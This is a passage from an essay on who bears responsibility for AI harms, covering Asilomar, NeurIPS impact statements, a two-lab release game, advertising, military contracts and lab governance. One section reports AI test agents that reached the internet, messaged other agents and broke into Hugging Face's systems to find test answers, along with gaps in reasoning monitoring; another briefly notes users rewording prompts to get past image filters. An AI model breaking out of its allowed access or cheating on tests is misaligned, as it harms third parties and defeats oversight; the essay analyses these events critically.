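The objection that scientists had no shareholders is harder to answer. A physicist who withheld a paper in 1940 lost some credit, but no investor lost any money. Asilomar was closer to commerce, and its commercial side is not encouraging. Company representatives attended, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers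 at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Stanford had argued that a patent would help control how people used the technology, but Yi finds little evidence that anyone controlled it effectively. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes, which he thought were often "beset with economic self-interest".

Amodei replies that a company can reduce temptation by choosing its customers, and can set an example for the rest. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that the other companies had followed Anthropic's safety commitments within a few months. But he acknowledges that the temptation remains, and in February 2026 he spoke of being under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

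The pressure is clearest on the question of speed. At Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, and Amodei said he wished they had five to ten years. When the moderator said they could just slow down, Amodei answered that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. In September, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Joliot reasoned similarly in 1939, when he published because he couldn't believe that everybody else would hold back. Still, it is hard to blame either man for doubting a pact that nobody could enforce. Ord (2022), who studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons, warns against treating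 that history as a template for other technologies, and there are far more AI companies today than there were fission laboratories in 1939.

Some scientists speak up only after their work has spread. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about its dangers. He told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Thompson says this excuse would clear everybody. When people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something so dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer on technically sweet problems. By 2023 he had stopped saying it, but companies around the world were already using his methods. After winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he said he would do the same again in the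 same circumstances, though he worried about where it would lead.

Hinton has a reasonable defence. For most of his career, neural networks worked so badly that the harm was hard to foresee. Early warnings also tend to fail. Szilard complained in 1935 that to many people it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

Amodei, at least, is warning early. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in the same month as his Davos remarks, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to wield it. His warnings have drawn criticism. Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in August he had to deny that he was to blame for the public's sense of doom about AI, though he conceded that there was a problem of trust. In October, with Anthropic about to go public, Senator Bernie Moreno accused him of an "alarmist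 approach", according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*. But unlike Szilard, who gave up publishing his results, Amodei issues his warnings while his company builds and sells the technology he is warning about.

Even scientists who accept responsibility have usually done so on their own authority. Breit's committee answered to nobody outside physics. Critics of Asilomar complain that it shut out the people the technology might affect, and Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that its real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Amodei seems uneasy about that idea. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman to make such decisions, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people deciding, and called for regulation, which would bind both scientists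 and social media entrepreneurs.

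## The case that responsibility lies with those who deploy and use a system

Amodei contrasts scientists with the founders of social media platforms, but people in both groups have defended themselves with much the same argument. A researcher who invents a general method can say that it has no fixed use, so its effects depend on whoever applies it. A platform executive can say that users decide what to post and what to believe. In both cases, the argument is that the maker supplies something general and responsibility lies with whoever chooses to use it harmfully.

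Researchers can argue that a general technology is neither good nor bad, and that responsibility lies with those who use it. This is the neutral-tool view. Platform companies have a similar argument, the intermediary defence, which holds that a platform only carries what others say and so is not responsible for it. US law protects platforms along similar lines, mainly through a statute known as Section 230, but a company can avoid legal liability and still deserve blame, so the law does not settle the moral question.

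### What researchers and platforms have said

Researchers rarely have to spell out the neutral-tool view, but in 2020 a leading conference required authors to discuss their work's effects on society. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 of the accepted papers. One team wrote, of the good and bad effects of its work, that "it really depends on the motivation of the users". It also warned that engineers might deliberately misuse its algorithm, but the harm it had in mind was to the performance of the system they were designing. Another team called its work "theoretical and conceptual in nature" and expected its impact to be the same. A third thought the benefits of foundational research far outweighed any risks "lying further downstream".

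Andrew Bosworth made the platform's version of this argument in December 2021, in an interview with Ina Fried of Axios for HBO. He had worked at Facebook for some fifteen years and was about to become chief technology officer of its parent company, Meta. When Fried asked about false COVID claims, he answered that individuals "choose to believe or not believe a thing", according to Axios' *Facebook exec blames society for COVID misinformation* (2021). *Andrew Bosworth* (Hendrix, 2021) includes a transcript that differs by only a word or two. Bosworth said that Facebook had run probably the biggest COVID vaccine campaign in the world, and that if some people still ignored good information, that was their choice. "You have an issue with those people," he said. "You don't have an issue with Facebook." When Fried objected that false claims had a huge reach on the platform, he called this a demand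 problem, because people wanted the information.

When Fried asked whether Facebook could make such claims harder to spread without banning them, Bosworth said it was already doing so. He also doubted that anyone, even at the leading scientific centres, was right often enough to decide what other people may say and hear. That is a reasonable argument against giving platforms too much power, but it is separate from the claim that users alone are to blame.

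The comparison with a neutral carrier is weaker. *Is Meta right to blame its own users for spreading misinformation?*, a blog post on the interview, points out that people plan terrorism by mobile phone and nobody blames the phone company. It argues that Meta's argument would be acceptable if Facebook didn't shape what people share, but Facebook's algorithms promote whatever is popular. A phone company connects the call that the caller dialled, whereas Facebook picks which posts to show someone who asked for none in particular. Bosworth described the algorithm as roughly a matter of what people want to hear. Hendrix adds that Facebook also recommends groups and contacts, so it influences the choices for which Bosworth holds users responsible.

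### The argument at its strongest

The best case for holding users and deployers responsible rests on the premises that makers cannot foresee most uses, that users choose freely, and that blaming makers would stop useful work.

The premise about foresight has a long history in the study of technology. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge, who wrote in 1982 that when change is easy, "the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. They also describe how programmers built general software to judge whether product reviews were favourable, and other people later used such software to predict suicidal intent. They use this example against the neutral-tool view, since software designed around shoppers may work badly on people who are suicidal. But the example also supports holding deployers responsible, because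 the original programmers could hardly have foreseen that use.

The user's free choice matters because usually only the user knows what the tool is for on a given occasion. A person who defrauds or humiliates somebody has chosen to do so, and blaming the toolmaker instead treats an adult as if he were unable to choose. It may also give him less reason to behave well.

The people who develop a general method receive very little of its benefit. If they were held responsible for all the harm it caused, they would have a strong reason to publish nothing, even when the benefit far outweighed the harm. This would affect university researchers most.

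The premises support one another. If makers can't tell good uses from bad ones in advance, they can take only blunt precautions, such as silence. And if users choose freely, they can answer for the harm, so excusing the makers doesn't leave victims with nobody to hold responsible.

Researchers and platforms rely on these premises to different degrees. A theorist relies mostly on being unable to foresee what people will do. Bosworth did not and could not make that argument. He told Fried that a service that brings people together will also bring together those with violent ideologies, and that he didn't think the problem was solvable. Hendrix draws the obvious conclusion that Facebook operates knowing that it contributes to conflict. The intermediary defence therefore depends much more on free choice.

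Free choice is a good reason to hold users responsible when they are adults who understand the tool and bear the consequences. But as Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues point out in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a job applicant doesn't choose the software that filters applications. The employer chooses it, and may not understand it either. Dent describes two researchers who sent 42 public-records requests to authorities in 23 US states, asking about predictive software used to help make government decisions. Only one jurisdiction could provide information about the algorithms and their development. Some of the others cited agreements with their suppliers, but many seemed unconcerned. An official who buys a system without being able to examine it has still made a choice, perhaps a negligent one, but that choice is a poor reason to excuse the supplier who kept the details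 secret.

The premise about foresight is weakest when the maker hosts the system. A company that runs its model as a service can check its logs, so it doesn't have to predict how people will use it. The worry about losing useful work is also much weaker. A researcher who can only publish or stay silent must give up the good uses to prevent the bad ones, but a host can refuse one request, close one account or switch off one feature. Users choose as freely as before and deserve as much blame, but the host can now step in before the harm occurs.

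Monitoring how people use a system reduces their privacy. Bosworth raised this point about WhatsApp and Messenger, where stopping bad conversations would mean giving up some of the privacy of all the others. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and few would want an employee to read what they write. So a company that can monitor conversations doesn't have a duty to read them all. But if it already analyses its customers' behaviour to sell them more, it can't easily object that checking for abuse would be an intrusion.

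A host may also watch closely and still miss a great deal. According to Hendrix, leaked Facebook documents show that the company's engineers rated its ability to detect vaccine misinformation as "bad in English and basically nonexistent" in other languages. This supports Bosworth's view that no amount of money or staff would remove every malicious use. But Hendrix replies that critics asked only for less harm. A company also decides how much to spend on detection, and in which languages, so it is partly responsible for its lack of control.

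### What happened when a conference asked

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main places where AI researchers publish. In 2020 it required every paper to include a section on the work's broader impact, meaning its possible good and bad consequences for society. The organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". The section didn't count towards the page limit, and reviewers could refer worrying papers to a team of ethics experts.

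The organisers also let authors write that the section did not apply if their paper was very theoretical, or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". With this exception, NeurIPS included a mild form of the neutral-tool view in its rule.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of the papers had in effect opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The share was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation (general methods for tuning a model), but only 2% in applications. This pattern suggests that the exemption reflected a real difference in how much researchers could foresee, and was not only a way to avoid effort. However, three quarters of the theorists did not opt out, even though they were allowed to.

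The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In a separate survey, just under half of the authors who replied said they had spent less than an hour on theirs. Ashurst and colleagues also found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since an author can praise a medical use without using any of these words. But it is consistent with the findings of other researchers, who read 300 statements more closely and found that some authors left out harms altogether or said there were none.

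University scientists did no better than companies on these figures. Papers by academics alone opted out slightly more often (11%) than papers by company researchers alone (7%), though the company figure rests on only eight statements. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, whose last-named author was Dario Amodei. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, whereas a doctoral student writing alone has no colleagues to do this.

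The study most directly relevant to the neutral-tool view, by Boyarskaya and colleagues, found that researchers often presumed general-purpose algorithms to be neutral. It describes the idea that ethics is a matter for practitioners and users, not researchers, as a "persistent and notable theme". The study covered only 35 papers, all of which had appeared online early, and it doesn't report how many took this view. Surveys such as University College London's are a better way to find out how common the view is in the field.

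If researchers leave ethics to practitioners, somebody should check that the practitioners have taken it up. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI, ranging from a small healthcare firm to a vehicle maker with more than 25,000 employees. All six agreed that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but said their development practices didn't do so. The healthcare developer said the firm thought about ethics even less because strict medical regulations had already settled most of it. Six people can't represent an industry, and they did worry about related matters, such as whether they could trace how a system worked. But a researcher who passes responsibility to people like these has little reason to assume they'll exercise it.

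NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The organisers replaced the section with a checklist that also covered matters such as reproducibility. It asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer no without risking rejection for it, and any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine.

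NeurIPS has since changed the wording. In its guidelines, NeurIPS (2022) told authors that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts". Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) still called for a discussion of negative effects and ways to reduce them. The sentence about foundational research is missing from this year's template, in which NeurIPS (2026) asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects. Authors who answer no, or that the question doesn't apply, should explain why. They should also point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use. For instance, someone who improves the quality of image generators might mention deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. Someone who finds a better general way to train neural networks doesn't need to mention them, even though it would help others train deepfake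 models faster.

In a separate question, NeurIPS asks authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse, such as an image generator, to describe their safeguards, for example filters or limits on who can use the model. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and asks only for a good-faith effort.

The conference now enforces its rules, but lightly. The organisers reject papers without review if they lack the checklist, although an honest "no" is still generally an acceptable answer. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers also tells researchers to consider foreseeable ways people could use or misuse their technology to injure or kill. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, and the conference can withdraw a publication that breaks its code of ethics.

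The experiment also gives some evidence about whether asking researchers to think about harm discourages useful work. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions in 2020, the year the section was compulsory, after several years of growth at roughly 40% a year. The requirement clearly didn't drive most researchers away, but an hour's writing is a very small burden, and the threat of a lawsuit might have a different effect.

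### One abusive image

The NeurIPS rules now cover roughly two questions: what an author could foresee and, if the author releases a model, what the author did to control its use. The same questions help to compare people who are more or less directly involved in a harm. In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student publishes a method that lets image generators produce a picture in a quarter of the usual time. A company builds the method into its model and sells access through a website. A customer uses the model to turn a holiday photograph of a colleague into a sexual image and sends it round the office.

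The customer knew exactly what harm would follow, because causing it was the purpose of his request, and he could have prevented it without anyone losing anything. Nothing the student or the company did reduces his blame.

The company didn't know about this customer or this colleague, but anyone who opens an image generator to the public should expect such requests, and after the first few weeks the company would have had records of them. It could refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs, block sexual images altogether, or close an account after the first attempt. A filter will sometimes block a life-drawing teacher or a breast cancer charity. Some customers will also find a wording that gets past it, and the company can't retrieve a picture from the phones of everyone in the office. Blaming the company for every image that gets through would therefore be unfair, but it does deserve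 blame if it launched without a filter, or if it could see from its own records that the filter was failing and did nothing.

The student could foresee only that faster image generation would make all images cheaper to produce, including abusive ones. She could not know whether her method would matter to this customer, who might have been willing to wait four times as long. She could have withheld the paper, but that would have denied faster pictures to everyone who wanted them for films or medical research, and once it was published she could do almost nothing. Her method falls between the two examples that NeurIPS gives, since it is a general technique but works only on image generators. It seems fair to expect a few sentences about abuse from her, and perhaps a warning to companies that adopt the method, but not to blame her for the image.

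The company may therefore be to blame even when the user is guilty. Bosworth told Fried that she had an issue with "those people" and not with Facebook, but Fried could have had an issue with both. One party's blame doesn't necessarily reduce the other's, and a company can fail in its own duty while its customer does something much worse.

Small changes to the case would alter these verdicts. If the student had also posted a trained model that anyone could run, she would have released a working tool, and the NeurIPS question about safeguards would apply to her. If the company had published its model's weights instead of running a website, it could not have seen the photograph or refused the request. That would excuse it for not stopping this customer, but it would still be responsible for publishing the weights, because it had full control when it made that decision and could expect some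 people to use the model in this way.

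## The case that incentives decide, whoever is in charge

Amodei thinks it matters that scientists run some of the labs, but many people in and around the industry think competition and ownership shape a lab's conduct much more than its founder's profession does. They argue that a lab must keep up with rivals and give investors a return to survive, so a physicist and a social media entrepreneur who took over the same lab would soon make much the same decisions.

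The moderate form of this argument is that leaders differ, but not by enough to outweigh the pressure on them. Few people would defend the extreme form, in which leaders make no difference at all. Amodei concedes part of the moderate form when he calls business incentives very hard to fight. The best tests are cases where people with different backgrounds came under the same pressure, or where the pressure on one person changed.

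### A game with two labs

In an invented game, labs A and B each have a powerful new model that they could ship now or hold back for more testing. If both hold back, each earns 3 units. If both ship, each earns 2, because they have rushed and still share the market. If only one ships, it takes customers from its rival and earns 4, while the rival earns 1. The first release also does 3 units of harm to outsiders. A second adds only 0.5, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already use the first.

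| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 3, B earns 3, outsiders lose 0 | A earns 1, B earns 4, outsiders lose 3 |
| **A ships** | A earns 4, B earns 1, outsiders lose 3 | A earns 2, B earns 2, outsiders lose 3.5 |

A lab that cares only about its earnings ships whatever the other lab does, because shipping earns it 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other ships. Both labs therefore ship and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the news site Axios applied the term to real AI labs in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

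Now suppose that the labs care somewhat about outsiders. Let *w* be the amount of its own earnings that a lab would give up to spare outsiders one unit of harm. If B holds back, A earns 1 more by shipping but does 3 units of harm, so A holds back only if 3*w* is greater than 1. A must therefore care about outsiders' losses more than a third as much as its own gains, which is a modest requirement. If B ships, A still earns 1 more by shipping, but holding back spares outsiders only 0.5 units of harm. Then *w* must be greater than 2, so A must care about outsiders' losses more than twice as much as its own gains.

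Lab A could be run by a scientist with a *w* of 0.5 or a platform founder with a *w* of 0.1. If lab B holds back, the scientist would hold back and the founder would ship, so it matters a great deal who is in charge. If B ships, both would ship. The case for incentives is that the AI industry is nearly always in the second situation, with at least one rival about to ship.

A lab seldom knows what its rival will do. If A thinks B will ship with probability *p*, then A's own release adds 3 − 2.5*p* units of harm on average, and A holds back if *w* × (3 − 2.5*p*) is greater than 1. A lab that cares about strangers as much as itself will hold back as long as it puts the chance of B shipping below 80%. The scientist with a *w* of 0.5 stops holding back once that chance reaches 40%. So a decent leader may ship only because they suspect the rival will, and making the labs' intentions clearer to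 each other can change what they do.

A fine would work even on selfish labs. If a regulator charged each lab more than 1 unit for shipping, both would hold back and earn 3 instead of 2. Selfish labs therefore have a reason to ask for such a rule, if it also binds their rivals. They could also restrain each other without a regulator if they faced the same choice repeatedly. Each could threaten to ship in every later round if the other shipped once. With these numbers, the threat works on a selfish lab that values the next round more than half as much as the present one. But a lab can't punish a rival for using a model it doesn't know about, and companies use some of their strongest models only internally.

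The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If a careless release put customers off, and a lab shipping alone earned 2.9 instead of 4, even a selfish lab would hold back whenever its rival did. A company can also change what it earns from each choice, for instance by choosing customers who insist on reliability, as Amodei says Anthropic has done.

### Facebook and ChatGPT

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation at Facebook, took tens of thousands of pages of internal documents when she left in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal* and the US financial regulator, and testified before the Senate that October. Some of the documents concerned Facebook's 2018 change to favour posts that drew comments and shares. Facebook's own researchers later warned that angry posts did well under the new system and that political parties were adjusting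 to it. According to one internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, didn't want a proposed remedy if it would noticeably reduce comments and shares.

Haugen told the television programme *60 Minutes* that nobody at Facebook was malevolent but that the incentives were misaligned. She said the company earns more when people look at more content, and that anger keeps them looking.

Zuckerberg replied that Facebook didn't put profit before safety. He pointed out that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts. He also said the company made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook, because research suggested that seeing more from their friends and fewer viral videos would be good for them. Both accounts could be right about different stages. Facebook may have made the change with good intentions and later decided that correcting it would mean giving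 up too much.

The Facebook case is better evidence for the influence of advertising than for that of ownership. Zuckerberg held more than half of the shareholder votes, so no investor could dismiss him for accepting lower profits. People who blame incentives can argue that he still had to compete with other services for attention, while those who agree with Amodei can reply that a different founder with the same votes would have accepted the remedy. It is hard to tell who is right with only one Facebook and one founder to examine.

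Advertising in ChatGPT is a better test because the pressure changed while the same person was in charge. In 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described advertising as a last resort. In January 2026, with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT without paying, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements. It promised to label them, to keep them from influencing answers and not to sell users' data to advertisers.

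Hassabis told the newsletter Sources that it was interesting that OpenAI had turned to advertising so early, and added, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue." Lehane more or less agreed about the reason, answering that a company that gives people access has to pay for the computing power somehow. Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter, thought it "a nice bit of spin" to present the decision as a democratic virtue. Amodei said that Anthropic was in no "death race" for free users, again crediting the company's choice of customers rather than its founders' training. Hassabis could wait because Google's existing advertising could pay for his research.

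Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February over the company's advertising plan. KFGO, a radio station, reported that she had "deep reservations" about it and saw "a potential for manipulating users". She wrote in the *New York Times* that OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She worried about what the company would do once it depended on advertising money, so OpenAI's present promises only partly answer her concern. Her resignation does not show that the advertisements have manipulated anyone.

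Anthropic, which does not sell advertising, lost a researcher in the same month. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, suggested in his resignation letter that it was hard to ensure an organisation's principles truly guided its actions, 10News reported. The letter was vague about what had gone wrong, but it is at least a sign that people can feel this tension in a company run by scientists that sells mainly to businesses.

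### Staff letters on military work

Staff also put pressure on companies, sometimes against the commercial interest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google said that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google nevertheless let the contract expire and published AI Principles promising not to develop technologies designed to cause harm.

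Conscience may have helped the employees win, but they also had bargaining power, since machine learning researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. The contract was also small by Google's standards. And the principles didn't last. In February 2025 Google dropped its list of applications that it wouldn't pursue, which had included weapons. Hassabis and another executive explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and should work with governments to protect people. That may be a good argument, but it is the argument from competition, and it came from the scientist whom Amodei most often cites as a peer.

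In early 2026 the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened the company's business with defence contractors. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep similar limits. TechRadar notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

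The signatories wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each one afraid that its competitor would yield, and that this tactic depended on keeping the companies ignorant of one another's positions. In the invented game, this means trying to lower each lab's estimate of *p*.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Altman said the deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, though critics doubted its terms were as strict as those Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI did what the incentives favoured if the critics were right, but if Altman's description was accurate, Anthropic's stand may have made it easier for OpenAI to get the same limits.

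Anthropic's refusal is difficult to explain by incentives alone. The company gave up government work when it had good reason to think that a rival would take it. In the game, refusing under that condition requires a *w* above 2. The refusal may also have pleased customers and helped with recruitment, which would make the loss smaller than it looked, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand, and the threat from the Pentagon was real.

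### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

The events at OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026 involved a dangerous mistake and a dispute about how far employees could discuss it with outsiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent, an AI program that works on long tasks by itself, exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should have done neither. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Within days, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability.

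Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion on its own. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July, the day after it made the connection.

OpenAI admits it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. Testers have good reason to remove some safeguards, because they want to find out what a model can do. But OpenAI also had not switched on its system for monitoring models' reasoning here, though it used the system in much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Somebody who thinks incentives decide would expect such a gap, since a company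 has the strongest reason to protect its paying customers. It could also have been an ordinary oversight.

OpenAI then paused some training of models meant for release and moved staff to work on safety and security. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But it took these steps after its agents had broken into another company, when the whole industry was watching and a second break-in would have been a commercial disaster too.

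OpenAI then asked for an outside investigation. Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at its offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, together with OpenAI's own. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, far more than the one or two that people had previously supposed.

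The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI objecting that the company might have limited an independent audit. OpenAI staff first saw warning signs in May, so the public has to rely mainly on the company's own account of the weeks when it could most easily have prevented the break-in. Still, OpenAI let outsiders look at internal records of an embarrassing failure, and their 91-page report made the attack look worse.

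On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to keep its promise on outside evaluators and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They wrote that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also denied leaking concerns about a new model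 to the press.

Each also gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him in a meeting, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never shared its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruitment and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had really dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

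OpenAI denied this, telling the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused them of doing so more than once and said the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo the company gave NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

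The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have legal reasons for not discussing former employees, and a safety researcher can mishandle information. But Balesni invited OpenAI to send its specific concerns directly to the three, which OpenAI could have done without telling the press. The researchers' worst fear about METR has not come true so far. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026, that METR would be one of four outside groups working inside the company.

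Even if OpenAI is right about the rules, the dismissals will probably make its remaining staff more careful about what they tell an outside investigator, because most of them have well-paid jobs to lose. Two ways to weaken that incentive to hold back are to protect whistleblowers by law and to have evaluators work inside a lab without depending on it for their jobs.

In a similar dispute at OpenAI in February, a safety executive lost her job after she had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT, KFGO reported. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". In both disputes the company gave a reason that outsiders couldn't check, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

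### The leaders who signed

A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of several frontier labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and so advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", including ways to check that a slowdown was happening. More than 1,200 people signed within a day or so. Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed, coined this use of "pacing", according to the letter she wrote with her two colleagues.

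Along with junior staff, the signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause. This is hard to explain if commercial pressure determines everything, because the people who profit most from speed were asking for help in slowing down.

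However, a purely selfish lab would also want a rule that bound everybody. In the invented game, it would earn 3 under such a rule and 2 without it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how much the leaders care about outsiders. Signing also required little of the leaders because, as Nolan points out, the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later, with a third party to support it.

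The signatories gave incentives as their reason, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. He also wanted the labs to start designing the arrangements voluntarily, before the government got involved. Doing that work would be a much better test of their leaders' sincerity, since it would take staff and money away from other work.

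Competition with China and the money at stake make a slowdown harder. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market now depends on optimism about AI. But governments have shown that they can change the incentives. By Nolan's account, in the two months before the statement the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Both companies complied and stayed in business. This supports the view that conduct follows incentives, but it also suggests that the incentives are partly a political choice.

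### Owners who can't vote

Some labs have tried to limit what investors can make them do. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter studied companies that appoint guardians of a social mission and give them the power to override investors. They found only three: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Ben & Jerry's guardians decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream through their Israeli licensee. Unilever, which owned the brand, lost billions in market value and then gave the licensee permanent rights. OpenAI's experience was similar. Its nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried as saying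 the board members "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left.

The 2023 episode at OpenAI is probably the best single piece of evidence that incentives matter. The directors had full legal authority and no shares to protect, and they still lost within days. The employees had more to lose, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also admired Altman and thought the board had behaved badly, so money was not the only reason for the revolt.

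OpenAI has changed its structure since then. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can block its actions on safety and security. On those matters the directors must ignore investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they are mostly supervising themselves. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board.

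On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to balance leaves directors a great deal of discretion, so it matters who chooses them.

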